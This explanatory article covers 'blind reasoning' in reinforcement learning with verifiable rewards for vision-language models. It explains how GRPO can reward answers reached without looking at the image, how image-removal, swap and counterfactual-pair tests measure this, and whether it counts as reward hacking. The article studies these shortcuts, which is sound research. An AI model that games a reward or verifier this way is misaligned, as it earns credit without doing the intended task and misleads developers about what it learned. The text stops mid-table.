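# Blind Reasoning and Text-Only Shortcuts in Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Models

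## What is blind reasoning, and why can it earn reward?

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user might give it a photograph, chart or geometry diagram with a question, and the model often writes several paragraphs of working before its final answer. Since about 2025, many developers have trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the correct answer is known, the scorer can be a short program that compares it with the model's final answer.

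The grading program has no access to the image. A model can therefore earn full reward by blind reasoning, which means producing an answer that does not depend on the image, often after a complete chain of reasoning. The answer may come from the wording of the question or from a guess among four options. If it is correct, it earns the same score as an answer the model read off the diagram.

A multimodal model uses a vision encoder, a separate neural network, to convert an image into a sequence of vectors. A small connecting layer turns these into "vision tokens", which the language model processes alongside the tokens (word fragments) of the question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, write the probability of a response y as π(y | x_t, x_v), where x_t is the text tokens and x_v is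 the vision tokens. This definition doesn't require the response to depend on x_v. The language model learned to continue text before it was connected to an encoder, and it can write a fluent solution to a geometry problem from x_t alone.

Training often leaves the vision encoder unchanged. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) froze it in all but their longest runs, so a given picture produced the same vision tokens before and after training. Any gains in those runs came from changes to the language model.

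### How the reward reaches the model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score answers. RLVR replaces this model with a verification function, which is code that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a reply follows an explicit instruction. For image questions, the function takes the response and the reference answer as input. Some developers also reward format. Ye and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for placing exactly one answer between the required markers.

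Most RLVR on images uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for text-only mathematics. For each question the current model writes a group of G responses, and the verifier scores them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, a number for how much better it did than its siblings:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A cap on how much a response's probability can change keeps each update small. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the extra network that older methods needed to estimate the model's expected reward on each question.

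Suppose a model gives five responses to a geometry question with four options, and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the correct response gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. (These figures use the population standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and the sample version gives +1.79 and −0.45.) The correct response gets +2 whether the model measured the angle in the diagram or guessed option B. If two responses are correct, one by looking at the diagram and one by guessing, both get +1.22.

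The standard form of GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so an invented side length in the middle of the working gets the same +2 as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that the reward reinforces hallucinated reasoning when it happens to end in the right answer. A variant in *DeepSeekMath* scores each reasoning step with a separate model, but that model must be able to judge the steps.

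GRPO gives a correct response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct. If k of G responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), which is 2 when one in five succeeds and 0.5 when four in five do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias in GRPO, in which advantages grow when a group is nearly all wrong or nearly all right. On a question the model usually fails, a single response that reaches the answer by luck therefore gets the largest advantage GRPO can assign in a group of that size.

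### Why the answer format matters

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all five responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a failure of RLVR, because the model then learns nothing from the hardest questions. But it also protects against blind reasoning, because GRPO does not reinforce blind responses on questions where they never succeed.

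How often a group contains both right and wrong answers depends on p, the chance that a single response is correct. Ye and colleagues give the formula

P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p^G is the chance that all G responses are right and (1 − p)^G the chance that all are wrong. For a group of five:

| Question, answered without the image | p | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, pure guess | 0.5 | 0.94 |
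| Four options, pure guess | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Ten options, pure guess | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Free-form coordinate question | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The last row comes from coordinate plots that Ye and colleagues built so that only the picture holds the answer. The questions ask for values such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Their untrained model answered 46,080 times without the image and was right 133 times. When they trained on these plots with grey canvases in place of the images, the formula closely predicted the rate of mixed groups. In three runs, accuracy on the coordinate questions at the first step was 0.003, 0.005 and 0.010. For these accuracies the formula predicts mixed-group rates of 0.015, 0.025 and 0.049, and the measured rates were 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050.

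A blind model can regularly earn reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing, however much the picture matters. Free-form questions remove the options but keep every clue in the wording, so a blind model can still get some right. Ye and colleagues also tested two other untrained models on free-form questions from ViRL39K, a public collection that many groups use for RLVR on images. With the images deleted, Gemma-3 still answered 31% correctly and InternVL3-9B 13%. Using those averages as p, the formula gives the chance of a mixed group as 0.84 and 0.50. These are upper bounds, since p differs between questions and a question that a model always or never gets right produces no mixed groups, but they are far above 0.015.

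Group size also matters. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. At p = 0.003, a group of 64 is mixed about 17% of the time, and a lone correct response would get an advantage near +8. The image studies by Ye, Zhang and their colleagues used groups of five.

The formula covers only correctness. In the grey-canvas runs, more than 60% of the groups for coordinate questions still had non-zero advantages at the first step, because some responses followed the required format and others did not. By step 30 the format score was close to perfect, so few of these differences remained.

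A mixed group does not necessarily teach the model a bad habit. If the model guesses at random and the answer key has no pattern, reward favours A on one question and C on the next, so the updates should largely cancel, apart from any memorising of individual questions. But when blind success correlates with something in the text, the updates add up.

### Routes to a right answer without the image

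A text-only shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer from the question text, the answer options or patterns in the dataset. Most of the examples below come from *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shows how a model trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, answered questions when the image was deleted or replaced with a blank one. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, condensed the reasoning in these transcripts.

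The text of a question often restates the conditions shown in its diagram. One question gives two parallel lines, an angle 2 of 35° and an angle 3 of 40°, and asks for angle 1. With a blank image, the model subtracted both angles from 180° and got the correct answer, 105°. The text left out only the arrangement of the angles, and there are few arrangements to try. A chemistry question about making ammonia depends even less on its image. The text indicates that the reaction gives off heat and asks which of four statements is wrong, and school chemistry is enough to answer it.

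A model can use the answer options to correct a wrong solution. Another question asks for the area of a parallelogram inside a square of perimeter 20. Without the image, the model calculated 12.5, found that it was not an option, and switched to 25, the right answer.

Given the same question with a blank image, the model treated the parallelogram's base and height as equal to the side of the square, as in a standard textbook figure, and multiplied 5 by 5.

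Sometimes the model invents image details that happen to fit. Ye and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same coordinate whenever they replaced a plot with a grey canvas, and that this was right between 2.5% and 10.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues describe a bar chart question where the model, without the chart, listed sales figures item by item and reached the correct count. They class the figures as hallucinated, yet the figures match the ones the model read from the real chart. The model may have met this question in earlier training, or the shortening may have carried values from one transcript to another, and both explanations are more likely than chance.

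The oldest route is the frequent answer, and researchers knew it well before anyone applied reinforcement learning to these models.

### Language priors before reinforcement learning

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task of visual question answering, in which a system is given an image and a question in ordinary language and returns a short answer. They pointed out that answers of a few words, or choices from a fixed list, are well suited to automatic scoring. Automatic scoring later made image questions convenient for RLVR.

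The VQA dataset had strong language priors, meaning that the wording of a question alone pointed to a likely answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This happened partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when the image contained one.

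To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues balanced the data question by question, because evening out the overall mix of answers would still have let a model exploit the link between a particular wording and its usual answer. They showed crowd workers a question with 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but the answer changed. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images in such a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. When trained on the old data, the strongest system they tested scored 60.4% on the old test data and 54.2% on the new, while a model that received only the question scored 48.2% and 41.4%. After training on the balanced data, the question-only model still reached 43.0%. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and in about 9% of cases the new image turned out to have the same answer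 as the original.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) also found that training and test questions in VQA v2 had similar answer statistics, so models could still gain by memorising frequent answers. They re-sorted the same questions into VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In one version, "tennis" is the most frequent sport in training and "skiing" in the test. Accuracy fell sharply for every system they tested. The system that had led on VQA v2 dropped from 59.7% there to 36.3% on VQA-CP, and the question-only model dropped from 43.0% to 16.0%. The test is harsh because it penalises a model for falling back on training frequencies even when the picture is unclear. The size of the drop therefore shows how much a system relied on those frequencies, not how poorly it processed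 images.

These systems mostly chose from a list of the 1,000 to 3,000 most common answers, and the question-only baseline learned little more than which answers go with which words. A vision-language model has learned theorems, textbook conventions and exam writers' habits, so it can often solve a question from the text alone where the older systems could only guess the most likely answer. It also writes out its reasoning, so a blind answer to a geometry question now comes with a plausible derivation.

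### Three claims to keep apart

It is easy to run together three different claims about images and answers:

- The question needs the image. This concerns the question, although it depends on who is answering, since a strong model may deduce from the text what a weak one cannot.
- The model's answer depends on the image. This concerns what a particular model does at the moment of answering.
- The model learned its improvement from images. This concerns the cause of a gain in training.

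None of these claims implies the next. A question about a bar chart may need the chart, but a guess among four options will still be right a quarter of the time. In the angle problem above, the text supplies the numbers, but a model may still read the diagram, so its answer can depend on an image it hardly needed. The difference between the last two claims is the least intuitive. Ye and colleagues trained models on geometry questions without images and found that they improved on questions with images, and that most of the improvement disappeared when the test images were removed. The models were therefore using images at test time, even though that training had included none.

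According to Ye and colleagues, removing images at test time shows whether a model depends on them, while finding out what taught the model requires a matched training run without images. A high benchmark score doesn't answer either question.

### Is it reward hacking?

Researchers disagree about what to call blind reasoning under RLVR. Gao and colleagues call it reward hacking, the usual term for a model raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term to a wider range of behaviour, but requires that the model exploit a misspecified reward without getting better at the task. It attributes the problem to the reward, since text-only rewards cannot easily verify visual evidence. In its experiments, rewards that check only the outcome tended to make the hacking worse.

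Ye and colleagues write that a model that earns its reward from text has not failed to look, because "nothing required it to". On this view, the verifier works correctly, and the problem is that a model can answer the training questions without the picture. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that some of the rewarded blind responses contain sound reasoning from the text and that reinforcing those may teach the model something useful.

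Much of the disagreement depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted correct answers to these particular questions, the model supplied them. If the reward was a stand-in for learning to reason about pictures, the model earned it without doing that reasoning. The choice of label also affects the remedy, which is a better reward in one case and better questions in the other. Some of the transcripts from Gao and colleagues meet the condition that the model isn't getting better at the task, and others don't. The ammonia answer is good chemistry, and it is hard to see what the model exploited. On the angle problem with the image deleted, the model added 35° and 40° to get 75°, then chose the option for 105°. A verifier that checks only the final choice would give both answers the same reward.

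## How do tests that remove or swap the image work?

A model can give a correct answer and a plausible derivation without using the image. To test whether it used the image, researchers ask it the same questions twice, once as usual and once with the image or the text altered, and compare the answers. Each alteration changes several things at once, so a drop in accuracy, or the lack of one, can have more than one cause.

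### Deleting the image

The simplest image-removal test deletes the vision tokens and keeps the question unchanged. A large fall in accuracy shows that the model's correct answers depended on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered the basic version of each question correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% of the time without it. The paper concludes that textual priors cannot answer these questions, but the test supports that conclusion only for these six models. The fall also doesn't show that the models read the images properly, only that they needed something in them.

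A model whose accuracy drops only slightly without the image can manage without it, but may still use the image when it has one. In the parallel-lines problem, the text gives both known angles, so a good student would also do nearly as well without the diagram. When the text repeats the information in the diagram, a small drop is reasonable, and any competent model will show a small average drop on a benchmark full of such questions.

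The result also depends on what the prompt tells the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 image questions to frontier models without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to benchmark prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers then tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, both with the image silently deleted and with a prompt that said there was no image and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three when the prompt asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored higher with silent deletion in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

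Asadi and colleagues suspect that the two prompts put the model into different modes of working, though they say this is an inference. Whatever the cause, anyone who screens a benchmark by asking models to guess will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

Some models refuse to answer instead of guessing when the image is missing, which makes the drop in accuracy look larger. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) asks models to choose between A and B on pairs of images with opposite correct answers. Without hints in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero when the images were missing, but none of its image-free answers followed the A/B format. If it had answered A or B every time, it would have scored exactly 50% because of the paired design, and the drop would have been about 16 points.

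Scoring rules can have the opposite effect. *HallusionBench* (2023), a test of language-driven errors and visual illusions, accepts "uncertain" as a good answer to one category of questions when there is no image, so a cautious model gets credit for a reply that would score zero elsewhere.

### Blank canvases and damaged images

Replacing the picture with a plain canvas keeps the prompt's structure, because the model still receives vision tokens. Ye and colleagues used grey canvases, and Gao and colleagues chose black or white at random. On the coordinate plots of Ye and colleagues, the models refused to answer only when the image was missing. With a grey canvas, the untrained 7B model answered every question in the required format but always gave 0 as the coordinate. No correct answer in that set was 0, so its blind accuracy was zero. The smaller 3B model scored above zero because its default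 answer was sometimes correct.

Blank canvases are also unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it treats real images. Removing an image and blanking it can therefore give different results. Ye and colleagues' untrained 3B model scored 17.5% on geometry problems with the real diagrams, 9.0% with grey canvases and 6.8% with no image.

When a test damages the image instead of removing it, the results depend on the type of damage. Gao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 42.9% with clean images, 42.7% with noise added, and 27.5% with patches of the images covered. Noise leaves a diagram legible, but a covered patch may hide a label needed to solve the problem.

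*Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed vision tokens at random on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. For two of the four models, removing 75% of the tokens reduced accuracy by only about 3%. The remaining quarter may still be enough to find an object such as a dog, because a dog usually covers many tokens and a vision encoder mixes information from across the picture into each one. The result therefore doesn't justify the paper's interpretation that the benchmark doesn't need vision. Partial removal can show that the image contains more than the question needs, but testing whether the question needs the image at all requires removing every vision token.

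### Swapping in another image

An image-swap test pairs each question with an image that belongs to another question. The model still gets an ordinary picture, which mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, but that picture can support a wrong answer. If the question asks which month had the highest sales and the swapped chart peaks in May, a model that reads the chart faithfully will answer May and be wrong. A model that ignores the chart may still guess the right month. Accuracy after a swap can therefore fall below accuracy with no image. The swap is a good test of whether the image influences the answer, but the drop in accuracy overstates how much the right image helped.

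The choice of replacement image also matters. Zhang and colleagues drew a random image from the whole dataset, which can put a bar chart next to a geometry question. Such a mismatch might lead a model to fall back on the text, making it seem to rely on images less than it normally does. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, controls the swap more tightly by drawing replacements from the same fine-grained subcategory, keeping the number of images the same and changing file names in the question to neutral labels such as "Figure 1". The question, reference answer and scoring rubric otherwise stay the same. However, some of these similar replacements may support the original answer, in which case a model that uses the image correctly would keep that answer.

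### Measures of the drop

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) define a set of measures for these tests. They run each question with the real image, a blank image, and a shuffled image taken from another question in the same benchmark.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Blank drop | accuracy with real images − accuracy with blank images |
| Visual reliance score | accuracy with real images − accuracy with shuffled images |
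| Image sensitivity | share of questions where the answer changes when the image is shuffled |
| Visual benefit rate | share of questions right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one |
| Visual harm rate | share of questions wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one |

The visual reliance score equals the benefit rate minus the harm rate, because questions the model gets right in both conditions, or wrong in both, cancel out. Image sensitivity is at least the sum of those two rates, since it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. A model can therefore have a visual reliance score of zero while the image changes many of its answers, if the changes help as often as they hurt. On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62% with real images and 62% with shuffled ones, but 42% of its answers differed between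 the two.

Zafar and colleagues treat an image sensitivity below 50% as a sign that predictions don't depend on the image. That threshold is too strict for yes/no questions. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that reads every image perfectly will change its answer after only half the swaps, because the other half bring in an image with the same answer. If 70% of the answers are "yes", the perfect reader changes its answer 42% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²). Image sensitivity should be compared with the perfect reader's rate before it is called low.

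A test that removes or swaps the image also needs a baseline for how often answers change between identical runs. *Frame Evidence* (2026), a benchmark on spatial reasoning over several images, ran two models twice on the same 288 questions with the same settings. Between runs, 7 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed (2.4%), as did 11 of InternVL3-8B's (3.8%). The number of correct answers changed by only one and two, respectively, so most of the changes did not show up in accuracy.

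### Correcting for chance

Subtracting accuracy without images from accuracy with them gives the drop in percentage points. To measure the fraction of performance that remains, several researchers divide instead. Asadi and colleagues define a "mirage score" as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. This ratio counts lucky guesses as remaining skill. A model that scores 80% on yes/no questions with images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, gets a mirage score of 0.63 even though none of its skill remains.

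Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level first:

blind retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

a_blind is accuracy without the image, a_image is accuracy with it, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. For multiple choice, c is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options. For free-form answers, c is set to zero.

The formula above follows from a simple account of guessing. If a model can answer a share s of the questions without guessing, and guesses the rest with accuracy c, its overall accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (a − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the value of s without images by the value with images cancels the 1 − c and gives the formula. Blind retention is then the fraction of the model's non-guessed correct answers that remains when the images are removed.

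Ye and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams.

| | BLINK | MathVerse (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image | 0.493 | 0.465 |
| Accuracy without the image | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| Chance level | 0.377 | 0.260 |
| Raw ratio | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Above chance, with the image | 0.116 | 0.205 |
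| Above chance, without the image | 0.032 | 0.134 |
| Blind retention | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The raw ratios are almost the same on the two benchmarks, but they understate how much the model needs the image because they include points it could get by guessing. Many BLINK questions have only two or three options, so random guessing already scores 37.7%. The model scored 11.6 points above that with the image and 3.2 points above it without. On MathVerse, it kept 13.4 of its 20.5 points above chance. The share kept on BLINK is 0.276 from the rounded accuracies and 0.271 from the exact counts, which Ye and colleagues report. The 95% intervals for the share kept, 0.09 to 0.45 on BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 on MathVerse, don't overlap.

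The blank drop doesn't show this contrast either. It is similar on BLINK (8.4 points) and MathVerse (7.1 points), although there was little above-chance accuracy to lose on BLINK.

Correcting for chance makes the ratio meaningless when a model barely beats chance with the image, because the denominator is then close to zero. InternVL3-9B beat chance by 2.6 points on the multiple-choice questions in the ViRL39K training set, and its blind retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same questions, so its blind retention is undefined.

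The result can also depend on the choice of c. On *HallusionBench*, the untrained 3B model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Ye and colleagues got a retention of 0.79 when they treated the answers as free-form (c = 0) and −0.26 when they treated them as yes/no (c = 0.5). When some answers are much more common than others, the accuracy of the best constant answer is a fairer baseline than 1/k. For example, a blind model that had learned to answer "yes" to every "Do you see a" question in the original VQA dataset would score far above a 50% baseline on them and would seem to retain real skill.

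### Moving the information into text, or out of it

Another test replaces the image with a caption. Ye and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each image without seeing the question, then had the tested model answer the question from the description alone. On geometry problems, the untrained 3B model scored 21.0% with captions it had written itself and 17.5% with the diagrams.

High accuracy when a caption replaces the image shows that text can convey the facts the question needs, but not that the question can be answered without the image, since the caption was written from it. Low accuracy may mean that the model cannot reason from the facts or that the caption left them out. In Ye and colleagues' test on coordinate plots, a larger model wrote captions of up to 384 tokens. The untrained 7B model scored 57.0% from the caption and 58.5% from the image on plots with 8 points, but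 13.0% and 42.5% on plots with 20 points. To show that a task requires looking at the image, researchers therefore have to use images that are hard to summarise in advance.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, move the information step by step. They wrote 1,000 physics problems in four versions with the same answer. Level 1 puts everything in text. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit, into a diagram. Level 3 moves the labels and quantities there too, and Level 4 turns the whole problem into one image with handwritten text. With A₁ to A₄ for accuracy at each level, the gaps are:

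- structure: A₁ − A₂
- variables: A₂ − A₃
- rendering: A₃ − A₄
- total: A₁ − A₄

Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% at Level 1 to 46.1% at Level 2, 38.7% at Level 3 and 35.8% at Level 4. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came at Level 3, where the models had to read quantities from the diagram and match them to the right objects. The drawn versions were not harder for the 100 high-school students tested, who scored 54.0% at Level 1 and 56.0% at Level 4.

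All four versions contain the facts, so a model that loses accuracy is failing to get them from the picture. In a removal test, by contrast, the facts are gone, so a model that was using them normally loses accuracy. The total accuracy gap depends on physics ability as well as vision, because a problem that a model cannot solve in any version adds nothing to it. Xiang and colleagues therefore separately examine the problems that a model solved at Level 1. GPT-5.4 solved 64.8% of those at Level 4.

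Zhang and colleagues reverse the test by removing the question text and keeping the image. They use rules to remove the given conditions and the question itself. When the rules fail, they delete all the text and leave an instruction such as "answer the question step by step". If accuracy stays high, the image must contain most of the problem. Geometry diagrams often do, with side lengths printed on them and a question mark at the unknown angle. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may have poor vision, or the image may not show what to solve for. Level 4 of *SeePhys Pro* avoids this ambiguity because its images include the question.

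### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two images with the same question that differ in one fact, so that the correct answers differ. Ye and colleagues, for example, draw a coordinate plot and ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the second version they move that point from x = −1 to x = 6 and leave everything else as it was. Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets both members right:

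pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ C_a × C_b

N is the number of pairs, and C_a and C_b are each 1 if the answer to that member of the pair is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

As with the balanced pairs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the image gives both members of a pair the same answer, provided that it always picks its most likely output. At least one of C_a and C_b is then 0 for every pair, so the model's pair accuracy is zero. *Beyond Correct Answers* found this with grey images, where the five models without format failures got exactly 50% of the individual answers right but no complete pairs.

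The proof requires deterministic answers. A model that guesses at random gets both answers right with probability 1/4 on yes/no questions and 1/k² on questions with k options. *NaturalBench* (2024) lowers the 1/4 to 1/16 by grouping two images with two questions and giving a point only when all four answers are correct.

Pair accuracy must lie between 2a − 1 and a, where a is ordinary accuracy over all the members. A model that gets 90% of the single answers right must get at least 80% of the pairs right, and one that gets more than 50% of the single answers right must be responding to the images on some pairs. Below 50%, a low pair accuracy is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the images or looked at both and misread one. Counting how often it gives the same answer to both members helps distinguish these failures. *NaturalBench* found that models were worse at getting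 one question right on two images than at getting two questions right on one image, mainly because they repeated the same answer whatever the image showed.

High pair accuracy is strong evidence that the image controls the answer, though perhaps not through the intended fact. The two images could differ in some incidental way, such as file size or brightness, that correlates with the answer. Ye and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart from such features, and some of their sets of plots narrowly failed the check. Pairs also take a lot of work to make, so most benchmarks have none and researchers use removal and swapping instead.

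### How many questions, and how many tries

Zafar and colleagues tested 100 questions from each benchmark. On PathVQA, the untrained model's visual reliance score was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.13. The interval widens as the swap changes the correctness of more answers. When the score is near zero, its standard error is roughly √((benefit rate + harm rate)/n), where n is the number of questions. If the swap changes correctness on 40% of 100 questions, the interval is about ±0.12. Narrowing it to ±0.03 at the same rate would take about 1,700 questions.

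Ratios such as blind retention are even less precise. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 two-option questions, the untrained 3B model scored 66% with images and exactly 50% without. Its blind retention is 0, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34.

Finding out whether a model can answer a particular question without the image takes repeated tries, because one correct answer may be a lucky guess. Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, they used three models and deleted 77% of the questions. If all three models had guessed at random, 1 − 0.8³ = 49% would have been deleted. The rest of the deletions reflect clues in the text, general knowledge or memory of the benchmark, but one correct answer isn't enough to tell those questions from the lucky guesses.

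*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual judgements, tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 tasks with the images and other media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 all three times. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of passing, about one in seven of the 67, or nine or ten tasks, would have been passed all three times. One question asks whether a seated musician could touch the director without standing up. The model correctly answered that the director was too far away, and gave a reason it could not have known without the image.

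Ye and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without, and define visual necessity as the difference between the two success rates. A question that the model gets right 12 times with the image and 4 times without has a visual necessity of 0.5. This value depends on the model as well as the question, so the same question may have a lower value for a stronger model.

### Removing images at test and in training

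Gao and colleagues tested their trained models with blank and missing images, but they report the untrained model's accuracy only with real images. If removing the image lowers a trained model's accuracy only slightly, reinforcement learning might be the cause, or the model might have relied on images just as little before training. Running the removal test on the untrained model as well shows which explanation is right.

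Even with both runs, a researcher knows only how dependence on the image changed. A matched training run without images fills that gap. In this blind training every image is missing, blank or mismatched, while the starting model, questions, reward and number of steps stay the same. Both trained models then take the test with real images. If a₀ is the untrained model's accuracy, and a_real and a_blind are the accuracies after ordinary and blind training, then:

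- gain from ordinary training = a_real − a₀
- blind gain = a_blind − a₀
- blind share = blind gain / gain from ordinary training
- gain due to the training images = a_real − a_blind

Zhang and colleagues cross the two kinds of removal. They train on clean or corrupted inputs, test on clean or corrupted inputs, and do this for both the training questions and unseen ones, which makes eight settings. The main possibilities are:

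| Does the gain survive without test images? | Does blind training give the same gain? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model improved at answering from text |
| No | Yes | The model uses images at test but did not learn the improvement from them |
| No | No | The training images taught the model something it applies to new images |
| Yes | No | The training images helped the model to learn a skill that doesn't need them |

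Only the third row supports a claim of visual learning, and identifying it requires both tests. Removing images only at test time cannot distinguish it from the second row. Ye and colleagues found the second row's pattern for much of the gain on geometry problems, where blind training gave a 3B model about half the gain of ordinary training.

The fourth row is a less obvious case, and a researcher cannot distinguish it from the third by only comparing training runs. With real images, a model gets more answers right, so more of its response groups contain both right and wrong answers, which gives GRPO more to learn from. But the model might be learning algebra from those groups. The images would then cause a real difference between ordinary and blind training without improving the model's ability to see.

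## Do models keep their scores when the image is taken away?

If the results of Gao and colleagues hold, a trained model can keep almost all of its score without images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on ViRL39K and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3% when they deleted every image, and to 59.8% when they replaced each image with a plain black or white picture. A copy trained with DAPO averaged 55.8% with images and 56.3% without them. The untrained model averaged 43.0% with images, so both trained models scored higher without images than it did with them.

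Other groups have run similar tests on the same model and found much larger drops in score. The conflict matters because the small drop is the most direct evidence that RLVR produces models that ignore the image.

### A closer look at the small drop

Gao and colleagues conclude that the GRPO model treats images as largely redundant and that the DAPO model treats them as noise. The evidence for the DAPO conclusion is weak. The rise without images is half a point, with gains on three benchmarks and losses on the other three. The DAPO training run also seems to have gone badly. With images, the 7B model scored only 1.1 points more than a 3B model trained with DAPO on the same data, whereas under GRPO the larger model led by 10 points.

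One of the printed scores must be a mistake. The GRPO model's text-only score on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, is printed as 34.1%, but the stated change of −3.5 points from 65.5% gives 62.0%. A score of 62.0% would also give the printed six-benchmark average of 58.3%, while 34.1% would give 53.7%. The neighbouring Geometry3K score is also 34.1%, so this looks like a copying error. With the corrected score, the drop on MathVista is still small.

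A bigger problem is that the untrained model's text-only score is missing. The closest substitute is its average accuracy of 27.5% with patches of each image covered. If deleting the image lowers accuracy about as much as covering parts of it, training raised accuracy by about 31 points without images and only 19 points with them.

On Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems, the contrast is sharper. The untrained model fell from 33.8% to 8.0% when image patches were missing, while the trained model scored 40.2% with the diagrams and 34.1% without them. Training would therefore have added about 26 points of text-only accuracy but only 6 points of ordinary accuracy. That is possible only if the model could already solve most of the problems it newly solved without diagrams when it had the diagrams, which would be a strange result of training.

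The sample answers raise a different doubt. In the bar chart question mentioned earlier, the transcript produced without the chart has the same sales figures as the one produced with it, as well as the same items ("Very", "Mill", "Cop" and "Dot") and the same stores ("candy" and "cook").

A model might guess a plausible sales figure, but it could hardly guess that an item is called "Cop". The question may have been in its earlier training data, the shortening may have mixed up the transcripts, or the image may have reached the model. Only the first of these would be a text-only shortcut, and remembering a question is much narrower than a habit of reasoning without looking at the image.

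### Two groups that found large drops

Ye and colleagues trained the 3B version of the same model on Geometry3K for 100 steps. Before training, it scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% with no image. After training, it scored 41% with the diagrams, 11% with grey canvases and 10% with no image, averaged over three runs. The gap between the scores with diagrams and with no image grew from about 11 points to 31, so most of the improvement depended on having the diagrams at test time.

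When captions replaced the diagrams, the trained 3B models scored 31%, about three quarters of their score with the diagrams. So without an image, the models mostly lacked facts that a few sentences could supply, such as lengths and labels.

Model size does not explain the disagreement, because Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model too. Its score on Geometry3K rose from 23.5% to 48.3% with real diagrams and from 8.0% to 12.5% with grey canvases. The model Gao's group trained scored 37.8% on the same benchmark with blank images, about three times the 12.5% that Ye's model reached with grey canvases.

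Zhang and colleagues ran the blank-image test on broader benchmarks, using a 7B model they trained with GRPO on Geometry3K. Gao's group also tested on three of these benchmarks, so the scores can be compared directly. Both sets of scores below are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO.

| Benchmark | Trained on ViRL39K (Gao's group), real images | Same model, blank images | Trained on Geometry3K (Zhang's group), real images | Same model, blank images |
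|---|---|---|---|---|
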